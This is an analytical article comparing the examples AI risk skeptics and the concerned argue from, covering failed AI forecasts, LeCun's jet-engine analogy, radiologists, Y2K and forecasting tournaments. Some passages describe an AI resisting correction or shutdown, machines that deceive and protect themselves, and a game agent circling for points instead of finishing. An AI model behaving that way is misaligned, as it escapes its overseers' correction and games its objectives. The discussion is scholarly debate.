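# The standard examples AI risk skeptics argue from, and whether they can be weighed against the other side's

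## Who the skeptics are and how a standard example carries an argument

Computer scientists, philosophers and forecasters disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The concerned give such an outcome a substantial probability, often 10% or more, while skeptics give it a low one. Some skeptics are optimists, who are calm mainly because they think engineers have workable methods for alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend.

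Experts stand on both sides. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 and warned of devastating effects from AI. TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year, reports that LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed fears of extinction as "preposterous". Bengio spent several years warning about machines that deceive people and protect themselves, but Fortune (2026) reported in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because he thinks his latest research points to a technical fix.

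### What the concerned fear

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main routes to extinction in the literature. One involves accidents and misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a pathogen. The other, which gets more attention, involves an AI system whose goals conflict with human survival.

The argument for this second route has five steps. People cannot say exactly what they want, as King Midas discovered when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Whatever final goal a system has, it will be helped by staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping that goal unchanged, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. A system able to improve its own design might do so repeatedly and end up far ahead of human ability. When people notice that it is not doing what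 they meant and try to correct it or shut it down, it has a reason to resist. Its resistance succeeds because by then it is also the better strategist.

Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, has made the obvious objection to an argument with this many steps, which is that doomsday depends on a long series of ifs and any one failure breaks the chain. The strength of this objection depends on how likely each step is. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 3%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 59%. The misuse route does not depend on any of these steps.

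### Four kinds of doubt

Skeptics doubt different things. Some think that dangerous AI is far off. A common line compares worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. One reply in the literature is that people already spend enormous sums on making AI more capable, so a better comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Even if these skeptics are right about the timing, that alone doesn't reduce the eventual danger.

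Others expect AI to be controllable whenever it comes. They say that engineers can switch a system off or reprogram it, and that a machine will not seek power unless someone builds that drive into it. A related argument is that products that misunderstand their users fail in the market.

A third group trusts society to respond. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that AI systems will probably fail in smaller ways before they fail in ways that threaten extinction, and that people will learn from the smaller failures. He gave the example of fairness, where someone noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly and a great deal of research followed.

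Other skeptics find the whole scenario improbable without relying on any one of these reasons. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has called it "very unlikely and speculative". In 2009 a panel of experts convened by the main American AI society reported similar skepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control.

One person can hold several of these doubts together. In a Facebook post reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), LeCun wrote that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and that any risk of one was decades away. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, he accepted that machines will one day match humans in every domain and said that people "will still be their boss".

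Critics such as Timnit Gebru, who argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now, belong in a different category. They are making a claim about priorities, which a person could accept at almost any probability of catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues examine this Distraction Argument and find no evidence for one of its main premises, that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. They suggest that the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction.

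The most detailed catalogues of skepticism come from its opponents. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists about three dozen objections under six headings, from "Too Far" to "AI Regulation Will Prevent Problems", and answers most of them in a few lines. Yampolskiy likens the stronger forms of doubt to climate change denial and proposes education as the remedy, because he finds it hard to see how an intelligent person could read the best literature and remain unconvinced. A longer sequel, also titled *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), sorts the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved".

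Both surveys are useful as inventories but much weaker as assessments, because they assume the skeptics are wrong and look for the reason. Their sorting is also flawed. The 2023 survey includes Shah's remarks among the errors, although it also records that he put the chance of things going well by default at 90%, which leaves a risk of 10%, about what many worried people would estimate. Skeptics have done little to provide a better classification. As Swoboda and colleagues observe, they have mostly made their case in interviews, in blog posts and on social media.

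### The two stocks of examples

Skeptics and the concerned both return to a few concrete cases. A standard example is a case of this kind: members of a group learn it early, return to it often and use it as a model for judging new cases. The skeptics' stock has four main items:

- Researchers' early forecasts of human-level AI, which failed.
- The Y2K computer bug and other technology scares that ended without the predicted disaster.
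- Language models, which readily grasp what people consider acceptable.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer, and which works in products people use every day.

The concerned draw on others:

- Large mammals died out on several continents after humans arrived.
- Evolution selected for leaving offspring and produced humans who use contraception.
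- A software agent in a boat-racing game circled for points and never finished the race.

None of these cases involves a superintelligent machine. Anyone who argues from them has to see such a machine as similar to the humans who lived alongside ground sloths, or to a date field in an old payroll program. Philosophers of science have an account of how people learn to see such similarities.

### Kuhn's exemplars

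Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, made the word "paradigm" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). One critic counted at least twenty-two senses of the word in the book. In a postscript to the 1970 edition, Kuhn gave the sense he thought most novel its own name, "exemplar". An exemplar is a concrete problem and its solution, like those students encounter in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters.

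He began from a common complaint that students read a chapter, believe they have understood it perfectly, and then cannot do the exercises. They get unstuck when they see that the problem is like one they have already solved. Newton's second law, f = ma, changes form with the situation, so knowing it is not enough. For a falling stone it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), and for a simple pendulum mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²). Students have to work through cases to learn what counts as the force, mass and acceleration in a new situation.

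Kuhn's best illustration involves three physicists. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another slope, however steep, and he came to see the ball as like a pendulum with all its weight at one point. Christiaan Huygens worked on a harder problem, a real pendulum, whose weight is spread along its length. He pictured it as many of Galileo's point pendulums fastened together, then imagined releasing them in mid-swing. Each would rise separately, but their common center of gravity could rise only to the height it had fallen from.

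Daniel Bernoulli then found a way to treat water running out of a hole in a tank like Huygens's pendulum. He supposed that the water's center of gravity sinks a little and that each particle then flies upwards separately with the speed it has gained, and he set the total rise equal to the fall. In modern notation, a particle with speed v can rise by v²/2g, so water leaves a small hole at depth h in a wide tank with speed v = √(2gh), a result physicists had long looked for.

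All three men used the same law, which their contemporaries stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent". Kuhn remarked that the sentence means almost nothing to someone who has never done the problems. Galileo passed on to Bernoulli a way of seeing one situation as like another, and nobody had to state a rule for the likeness. Kuhn thought no complete list of criteria would answer someone who asked a physicist, "Similar with respect to what?"

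This skill is neither mysterious nor irrational. Bird (2012), in *What Can Cognitive Science Tell Us About Scientific Revolutions?*, compares it to the trained eye of an art expert and to case-based reasoning, in which a person or a program approaches a new problem by finding the most similar old one. The art historian Max Friedländer described attributing a painting to Memling at a glance, but a later dealer, quoted by Bird, judged that only about half of Friedländer's attributions have lasted. Kuhn himself allowed that people who have seen a likeness can then look for criteria and change their minds. In his example, a man thinks he sees his mother walk into a shop, then realizes from the woman's hair color that he was mistaken.

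The standard examples in the AI debate differ from Kuhn's exemplars in several ways. A physics exemplar is a solved puzzle, but no one has solved the problem of whether people can keep control of a machine far more capable than they are. None of the examples on either side can therefore serve as a standard for judging later solutions, which is one function of exemplars according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. The debate looks more like what Kuhn called a pre-paradigm period, when rival schools have no agreed achievement to build on and devote much of their effort to arguing about fundamentals. Kuhn also held that rival theories may lack a common measure, a thesis called incommensurability, but whether it applies to two sets of examples is a separate question. Kuhn's exemplars are also all successes, while the failed forecasts and the circling boat are failures,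 so they fit better with case-based reasoning, which stores bad cases along with good ones.

The idea that people learn which things to see as alike carries over to the AI debate. Bird cites research in which novices sorted physics problems by the objects in them and experts by the principle needed to solve them. Years spent building products, or thinking about evolution, could plausibly have a comparable effect on what someone notices about an AI system, though this is still a conjecture.

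### Four jobs an example can do

An example can serve as one case in a statistical series. LeCun uses failed forecasts this way when he says that for 12 or 15 years people have been announcing that human-level AI is just around the corner, and have been wrong every time. Such an argument needs a reference class, the set of past cases with which the new case is grouped, and a base rate, how often the outcome occurred in that set. A single case adds very little, and the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of class. A crude version of the argument holds that machines have never killed millions of humans, so by induction they never will. Yampolskiy reprints it from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's collection of remarks that AI researchers may live to regret.

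One real case is enough to prove that something is possible, even if the case is unusual. In 2022 researchers showed that an AI system designed to find medicines could instead generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The boat-race agent is another such case. It proves that training on a score can produce a system that scores well but misses the point of the game. It doesn't show how often this happens in systems that matter.

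A single counterexample can also refute a claim, but only a claim about all cases. LeCun answers the claim that intelligent beings want to dominate by saying that orangutans are almost as smart as humans and have no such desire, because they are not a social species. If he is right about orangutans, the universal claim is false. But people concerned about AI risk rely on a different claim, that a capable system will usually find power useful for its goals, and the orangutan example does not refute it. Russell's list also includes the remark that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. That refutes only the idea that every superhuman skill is dangerous, which is not what the concerned argue.

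Finally, an example can be a picture that shapes how people interpret what they see. The Midas story is a myth, so it isn't evidence of anything, but a person who has it in mind will see an odd result from a trained system as a badly worded wish. This use is the closest to Kuhn's exemplar and the hardest to argue with, because facts can show that a picture fits badly but can't prove it false. Arguments often go wrong when someone switches between uses without noticing, for instance by proving that something can happen and then talking as though they had shown how often it does.

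### LeCun's turbojet

LeCun has compared AI safety to jet engine safety for years. TechSpot, quoting the BBC, reports him saying that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. The forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes a version set in 1920, in which he adds that slight mistakes may hurt some people, as cars and airplanes have, but "will not wipe out humanity". He told TIME that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without testing it and hoped for the best.

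LeCun gave the fullest version of the turbojet argument in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He says engineers made turbojets reliable enough for a two-engine airliner to fly halfway around the world by fine-tuning designs for decades, not by discovering a general principle of turbojet safety. According to him, General Electric has no separate group for turbojet safety because a better turbojet is a safer turbojet. He thinks the same will be true of AI.

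| Jet engines | AI, as LeCun maps it | What the match depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The engine nobody had built in 1920 or 1930 | Human-level AI now | Whether today's systems are early models of the dangerous kind |
| Decades of fine-tuning | Slow progress from cat-level machines upwards, with people correcting the guardrails as they go | Whether ability grows slowly enough for correction |
| A better engine is a safer one | A more useful AI system is a more controllable one | Whether usefulness and control stay together in a system that has goals |
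| A crash that kills the people aboard | An error that hurts some people | Whether anyone can try again after the worst failure |

Jet engines are a strong counterexample. They refute the claim that engineers can never make a complex and dangerous machine reliable without first having a theory that guarantees its safety. They also prove that patient adjustment can make a machine dependable even when it has hundreds of ways to blow up.

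LeCun goes further and concludes that AI will in fact become safe the way jet engines did, but one example cannot show how often technologies become safe. He says that safety will come as it has with every new technology, but he does not count the cases. A fair count would include inventions that nobody made safe enough to keep using, such as the hydrogen-filled passenger airship. His argument therefore rests mostly on the comparison itself. Someone who thinks of AI as a jet engine expects bench tests and steady improvement, and people who worry about AI then look like people in 1930 worrying about a machine that no one had designed.

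LeCun's engine comparison resembles a remark that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss, that nobody wrote rules for airplanes before working out how to fly. They answer that AI is already in use, so invention and safety work have to proceed together. LeCun can reply that the dangerous machine will not develop from today's language models, and he believes that human-level AI needs conceptual breakthroughs first. But he conceded to Fridman that language models are not controllable. The safe engine in his comparison is a different design he calls objective-driven AI, in which guardrails are part of the objective the system has to satisfy. He also says that many people in AI think they already have the right approach and need only scale it up. If they are right, the first very capable systems will be of the kind he calls uncontrollable.

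The remark about General Electric also leaves out the regulators who certify an engine before airlines may fly it and the investigators, independent of the manufacturer, who study crashes. Aviation did need specific provisions for safety, even if the engineers who build them into an engine also improve its thrust.

The last row of the table is the hardest. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's answer that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind today's aviation safety. LeCun accepts that AI will cause harms of this sort. But trial and error makes airplanes safer after a crash only because there are later flights.

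*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the premises behind opinions on Fridman's podcast, then looked for the points where opposing speakers contradict each other. It found that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology and that both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a large population of good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of measure and countermeasure holds for a risk that allows no second chance. Their disagreement is fairly typical of the podcast's opposed arguments about extinction, where two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts and 19% were about present facts. A 2023 forecasting study that brought the two camps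 together had also found little conflict over values.

On the other side, Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine. His analogy assumes more than LeCun's does, because known laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, whereas he still has to show that lasting control is impossible. His separate argument, that control would require enormously complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more, has to show this without relying on the analogy.

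The jet engine example helps LeCun least with the main worry of people concerned about AI risk, that a system might resist correction. A turbojet has no plans that a repair would interrupt, so there is no record of one resisting a mechanic. When Fridman asks about this, LeCun turns to other arguments: the desire to dominate has to be hardwired, designers will have every incentive to make AI submissive, and if one system goes rogue there will be "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". These are claims about how AI systems will behave, and evidence for them would have to come from AI systems.

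## Failed predictions about artificial intelligence

Skeptics who want evidence about AI itself, rather than about other technologies such as jet engines, often start with the field's past forecasts. Researchers have been predicting dates for human-level machines since the 1950s, and the early dates passed without one. These predictions did fail, but some of the quotations used as examples are taken out of context, and one may be made up.

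### The early forecasts

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a speech to operations researchers in November 1957. He wrote it with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". They also expected that, in the same ten years, a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

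The chess prediction came true in 1997, 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games. The Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, reprints enough of the speech to show that the two men based their predictions on existing programs. One designed small electric motors, another played decent checkers, and their own found mathematical proofs. They assumed that progress would continue at the same speed, though Simon warned his audience that there were still very few such programs.

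In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This was his boldest prediction, and people usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts back to their sources for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI risk, and found that the rest of the passage makes this one less extreme. Simon was applying the economist's principle of comparative advantage. Even if machines can do every job, it is more efficient to use them where their lead over people is greatest and leave people the rest. He expected that people in 1980 would still operate earth-moving equipment and serve customers face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, admires the essay for its account of how people and machines would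 divide the work. The prediction still failed badly as a forecast of what machines would be able to do by 1980.

Another quotation that skeptics favor may be false. In November 1970 Life magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. A colleague who had spent a lot of time with the reporter complained of imaginary quotations. As Muehlhauser points out, the article also misspells the name of the robot it describes and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Skeptics lose little by dropping this quotation, because Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

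The mathematician I. J. Good made the early forecast that most resembles today's worries about AI. He described a machine that designs a better machine, setting off an explosion of progress. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1970 he had changed his guess to about 1994, give or take ten years.

These men were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them later. Even so, more than half of the group was too optimistic, since no such machine existed when the 50 years ended in 2022.

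The public forecasts nearly stopped after about 1973. Muehlhauser knows of only three that individuals published between 1971 and 1992. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow job, and senior researchers warned one another about hype at the time. Experts therefore have not promised human-level AI in every decade since the 1950s, as people sometimes claim.

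### The early skeptics

Some people saw at the time that the optimists were expecting too much too soon. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said he would bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

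The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a fuller case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that people cope with ambiguity and notice what matters without following explicit rules, so programs built from such rules would do well on simple problems and then stall. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but concluded that its criticisms were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. *AI prediction case study 2* also argues that events partly vindicated Dreyfus, but that it was reasonable for researchers in 1965 to ignore him, because outsiders' predictions are usually wrong.

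Dreyfus overreached too. He belittled the chess programs of his day, and in 1967 he lost a game to a new one, MIT's Mac Hack. More seriously, he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument covered only computers that follow explicit rules. Today's neural networks run on digital computers but learn from examples.

James Lighthill, a British mathematician, reached a similar verdict in a 1973 report for the public body that funded science in Britain. He found that methods that worked on toy problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly. The government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. Like Dreyfus, Lighthill was largely right about the methods he examined but had no evidence about methods that nobody had invented yet.

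### Counting the forecasts

A handful of famous quotations can't show how often predictions about AI fail. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to replace the anecdotes with a count, using 257 predictions that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute, an organization worried about AI risk. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the named year if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance. He made no adjustment if a forecaster gave a date only for AI somewhat below or above human level.

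The results seemed to count against the forecasters. Of the 62 predictions that the study classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others. A popular explanation is that a date about 20 years away is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant, but far enough that they are unlikely to be proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

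Part of Armstrong and Sotala's study rested on a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public data never divided people into experts and non-experts. The 62 "experts" matched a column for predictions that relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, so these data don't support their finding that experts do no better than anyone else.

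Their comparison with past failures has a different flaw. They found that the 15 predictions already proved wrong looked much like the whole collection, and inferred that newer forecasters were probably repeating old mistakes. But failed forecasts are mostly short-range ones, because the long-range ones haven't come due. If three people in 2000 predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, only the ten-year forecast could have failed by 2012. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows that this selection effect invalidates the inference.

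The clustering of predicted dates held up better when Armstrong sorted the forecasters properly, with 36% of all predictions still falling 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and 27% among other AI researchers.

The collection is still a weak basis for statistics. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that its editors cut the 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey averages and statements that were not about general AI. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of the 65 come from five early AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew one another, and a set of interviews by one blogger. The median predicted date was 2030 both before and after the editing, so about half of the forecasts cannot have failed yet.

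A run of failed predictions is also an unreliable guide to whether the next one will fail, because premature announcements pile up before any achievement that people eagerly expect, whether it is five years away or a hundred. Someone who announced every year from 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years would have been wrong 30 times in a row and then right in 1987. In 1986, that record would have looked like excellent evidence against the next forecast.

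The record does justify distrust of confident dates, including confident claims that human-level AI is a century away. Armstrong and Sotala explain why such dates are so poor. Experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets such feedback about a machine that doesn't exist. People are also much better at scheduling work that needs only money and effort than work that needs new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala give a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859, as an example of something very hard to schedule.

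### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasters have often erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, and 89 experts in various fields. The superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for high school students, in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

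The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
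| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on these tests, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much from green hydrogen and from machines that capture carbon dioxide. Predicting no change worked at least as well as individual forecasters' predictions, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Expecting little change generally helps forecasters, but it made their predictions on these AI questions badly wrong.

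Recent forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed forecasts for 2025 and found that people had expected a top score of about 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best systems ended the year near 80%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares a longer list of predicted dates with the actual ones. AI wrote Python code for standard sorting algorithms in 2021, five years ahead of the forecast, but it could not fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021, the predicted date.

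Skeptics have made their own failed predictions, and the worst are about what AI will never do. On Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object lying on it, because he believed that no text explains this. By 2023, chatbots were correctly answering what happens to the object. LeCun could object that a correct answer doesn't prove understanding, or that the models had by then read about his example, but he had said they would never learn it. Like Dreyfus, he noticed a real weakness in current systems and declared it permanent.

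Experts' forecasts for human-level AI have meanwhile become earlier. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The combined forecast for automating every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions are similar enough that the 69-year gap is a good reason not to rely on either answer.

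Individuals have moved even further. Daniel Kokotajlo was lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. In 2018, his median date for AGI was 2070, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. At the other extreme, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%.

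### Radiologists and slow adoption

Skeptics' favorite modern example is a failed prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, because he is now one of the best-known people warning about AI. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to the fullest version of the quote, on the medical imaging education site MRIquestions, he thought it "completely obvious that within 5 years" deep learning would do better than radiologists, though he said it might take ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. A doctor who was in college at the time and went into radiology anyway recalled in The New Republic that the late 2010s were full of articles announcing the end of the profession.

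The ten years are now up. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* notes that the Mayo Clinic's staff of radiologists in Rochester, Minnesota, had grown by 55% since 2016, to 400. Fortune reported in May 2026 that the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, describes a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. That much-shared figure is less relevant, because technicians operate the scanners and Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who read the results.

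Hinton has conceded that his prediction about AI replacing radiologists was partly wrong. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports his explanation that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis. He says he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he described the forecast more narrowly, as saying that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years, but that version also failed.

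The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room when Hinton spoke in 2016, regards the claim that AI would take over diagnosis from images as a prediction within Hinton's expertise. He thinks the advice to stop training radiologists, however, depended on many other matters that Hinton knew much less about.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from developing products that use it, and both from adoption, when people and organizations change how they work. Methods can improve within months, but adoption takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organizations have to redesign jobs and regulators want proof of safety. Electric motors brought factories little benefit until owners rebuilt the factories around them, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against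 measuring adoption by the number of users. In a 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but their use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

If they are right, a skeptic can accept that AI has exceeded forecasts on mathematics tests and still expect the world to change slowly. Simon relied on a similar distinction in 1960, between what machines could do and the jobs employers would give them.

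The employment figures for radiologists can't establish that slow adoption is the obstacle, because they would look the same if AI weren't yet good enough to do the whole job. According to Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, the tools can now detect abnormalities, measure tumors, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and sometimes draft an interpretation. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can even slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which of its findings are false. That is partly a complaint about the software's accuracy. A hospital that declined to use a tool better than its doctors would be much clearer evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

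Radiology is also an unusually favorable case for the skeptics because it is a licensed profession in a regulated industry, with growing demand. Someone writing software or running a fraud from home doesn't need anyone's approval to let an AI system do more of the work.

### From dates to danger

If predicted dates for human-level AI have repeatedly been wrong, the next one deserves little trust. That conclusion is only about timing. Good's guess of 1978 was wrong, but this doesn't count against his idea that a sufficiently capable machine could design a better one, because that idea includes no date.

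When forecasters expect AGI to arrive affects how much danger they see this century. Hadshar reports a follow-up survey of some of the tournament's participants. The superforecasters surveyed put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% assuming AGI arrives by 2070. With the same assumption, the domain experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%. This narrowed the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement must have other causes.

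For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts in 2023 from people chosen because they disagreed about the risk. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Yet their final estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% and 20%. The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2450 for the skeptics and 2045 for the concerned group. Failed forecasts of human-level AI can't show how long it would take to get from human-level AI to that displacement, because that period hasn't begun.

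A skeptic who argues from missed dates to low danger must also assume that whatever made people expect AI too early makes them overrate its danger. The early record gives this assumption little support, because Simon and Minsky expected AI too early but were hopeful about it rather than afraid. Hinton fits better, since he made a bad forecast and also warns of catastrophe. He considered one task and neglected everything that determines whether a hospital hands that task over to AI. Someone who reasons like that could also overestimate how soon armies or power companies will give AI control of critical systems. The same error would matter much less to a warning that a small group could use AI to design a pathogen, because the group would not have to wait for any institution to adopt AI.

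The tournament allows a rough test of the premise. If poor judgment about the near future went with exaggerated fear, the less accurate forecasters should have given higher estimates of long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy and those estimates. The test is weak, because it used only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, but its result supports neither the skeptics nor the other side. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews, who works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, argues that others should keep an open mind because of the forecasting record of people who worry about AI. A good record on AI's progress would justify listening to their forecasts of progress, but it would not show that their estimates of extinction risk are better than the skeptics'.

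Some skeptics rely on a different premise, that slow adoption makes people safer because regulators and engineers will use the extra years to notice problems and fix them. That is plausible for failures that appear early, but less plausible for a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop. The superforecasters themselves don't expect time to remove the risk. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, they put the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so about two-thirds of the risk they see comes at least 30 years after AGI arrives.

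## Y2K and earlier technology panics

Among alarms about other technologies, skeptics most often cite Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed from 1999 to 2000. January 1 passed quietly, and many people concluded that experts had frightened the world over nothing. People concerned about AI often conclude instead that engineers removed a real danger just in time. The records suggest that engineers did prevent serious problems in some machines, but that the fear was unfounded for others.

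### The two-digit year

Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of a year. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, gives the example of someone born in 1950. In 1999 a program could find that person's age by subtracting 50 from 99, which gives 49. A year later it would subtract 50 from 0 and get −50. A program given a negative age might carry on, copy it into a database or stop working, and it was almost impossible to predict which.

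American data standards from 1968 and 1971 allowed two-digit years, which saved memory when it was expensive, and programmers kept using them after the price fell. The computer scientist Robert Bemer published the first warning in 1971 and a blunter one in 1979. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) describes a later warning. In 1986 Anderson handled communications security for a bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit years. His boss pointed out that the software would begin to fail in 1999, starting with 180-day deposits. Senior managers refused to change the plan, the boss resigned, and the bank eventually spent a fortune on the problem he had predicted.

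Few politicians paid attention to Y2K until the late 1990s. In June 1998 Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, said he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. The committee's February 1999 report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, referred to a "worldwide collective crisis".

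Much of the fear was about embedded chips, the small processors inside elevators, power stations and medical equipment, because nobody knew which ones depended on the date. A minority stored water and canned food because they expected civilization to collapse. Anderson doubted the wilder forecasts, but he had the bug partly in mind when he bought a secluded house with a well in 1996.

### The repairs and the faults

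Engineers searched old programs for dates, rewrote or replaced the faulty programs, and tested the results. This took years in large organizations. The US federal government began coordinated work in 1995 and had not finished by mid-1999.

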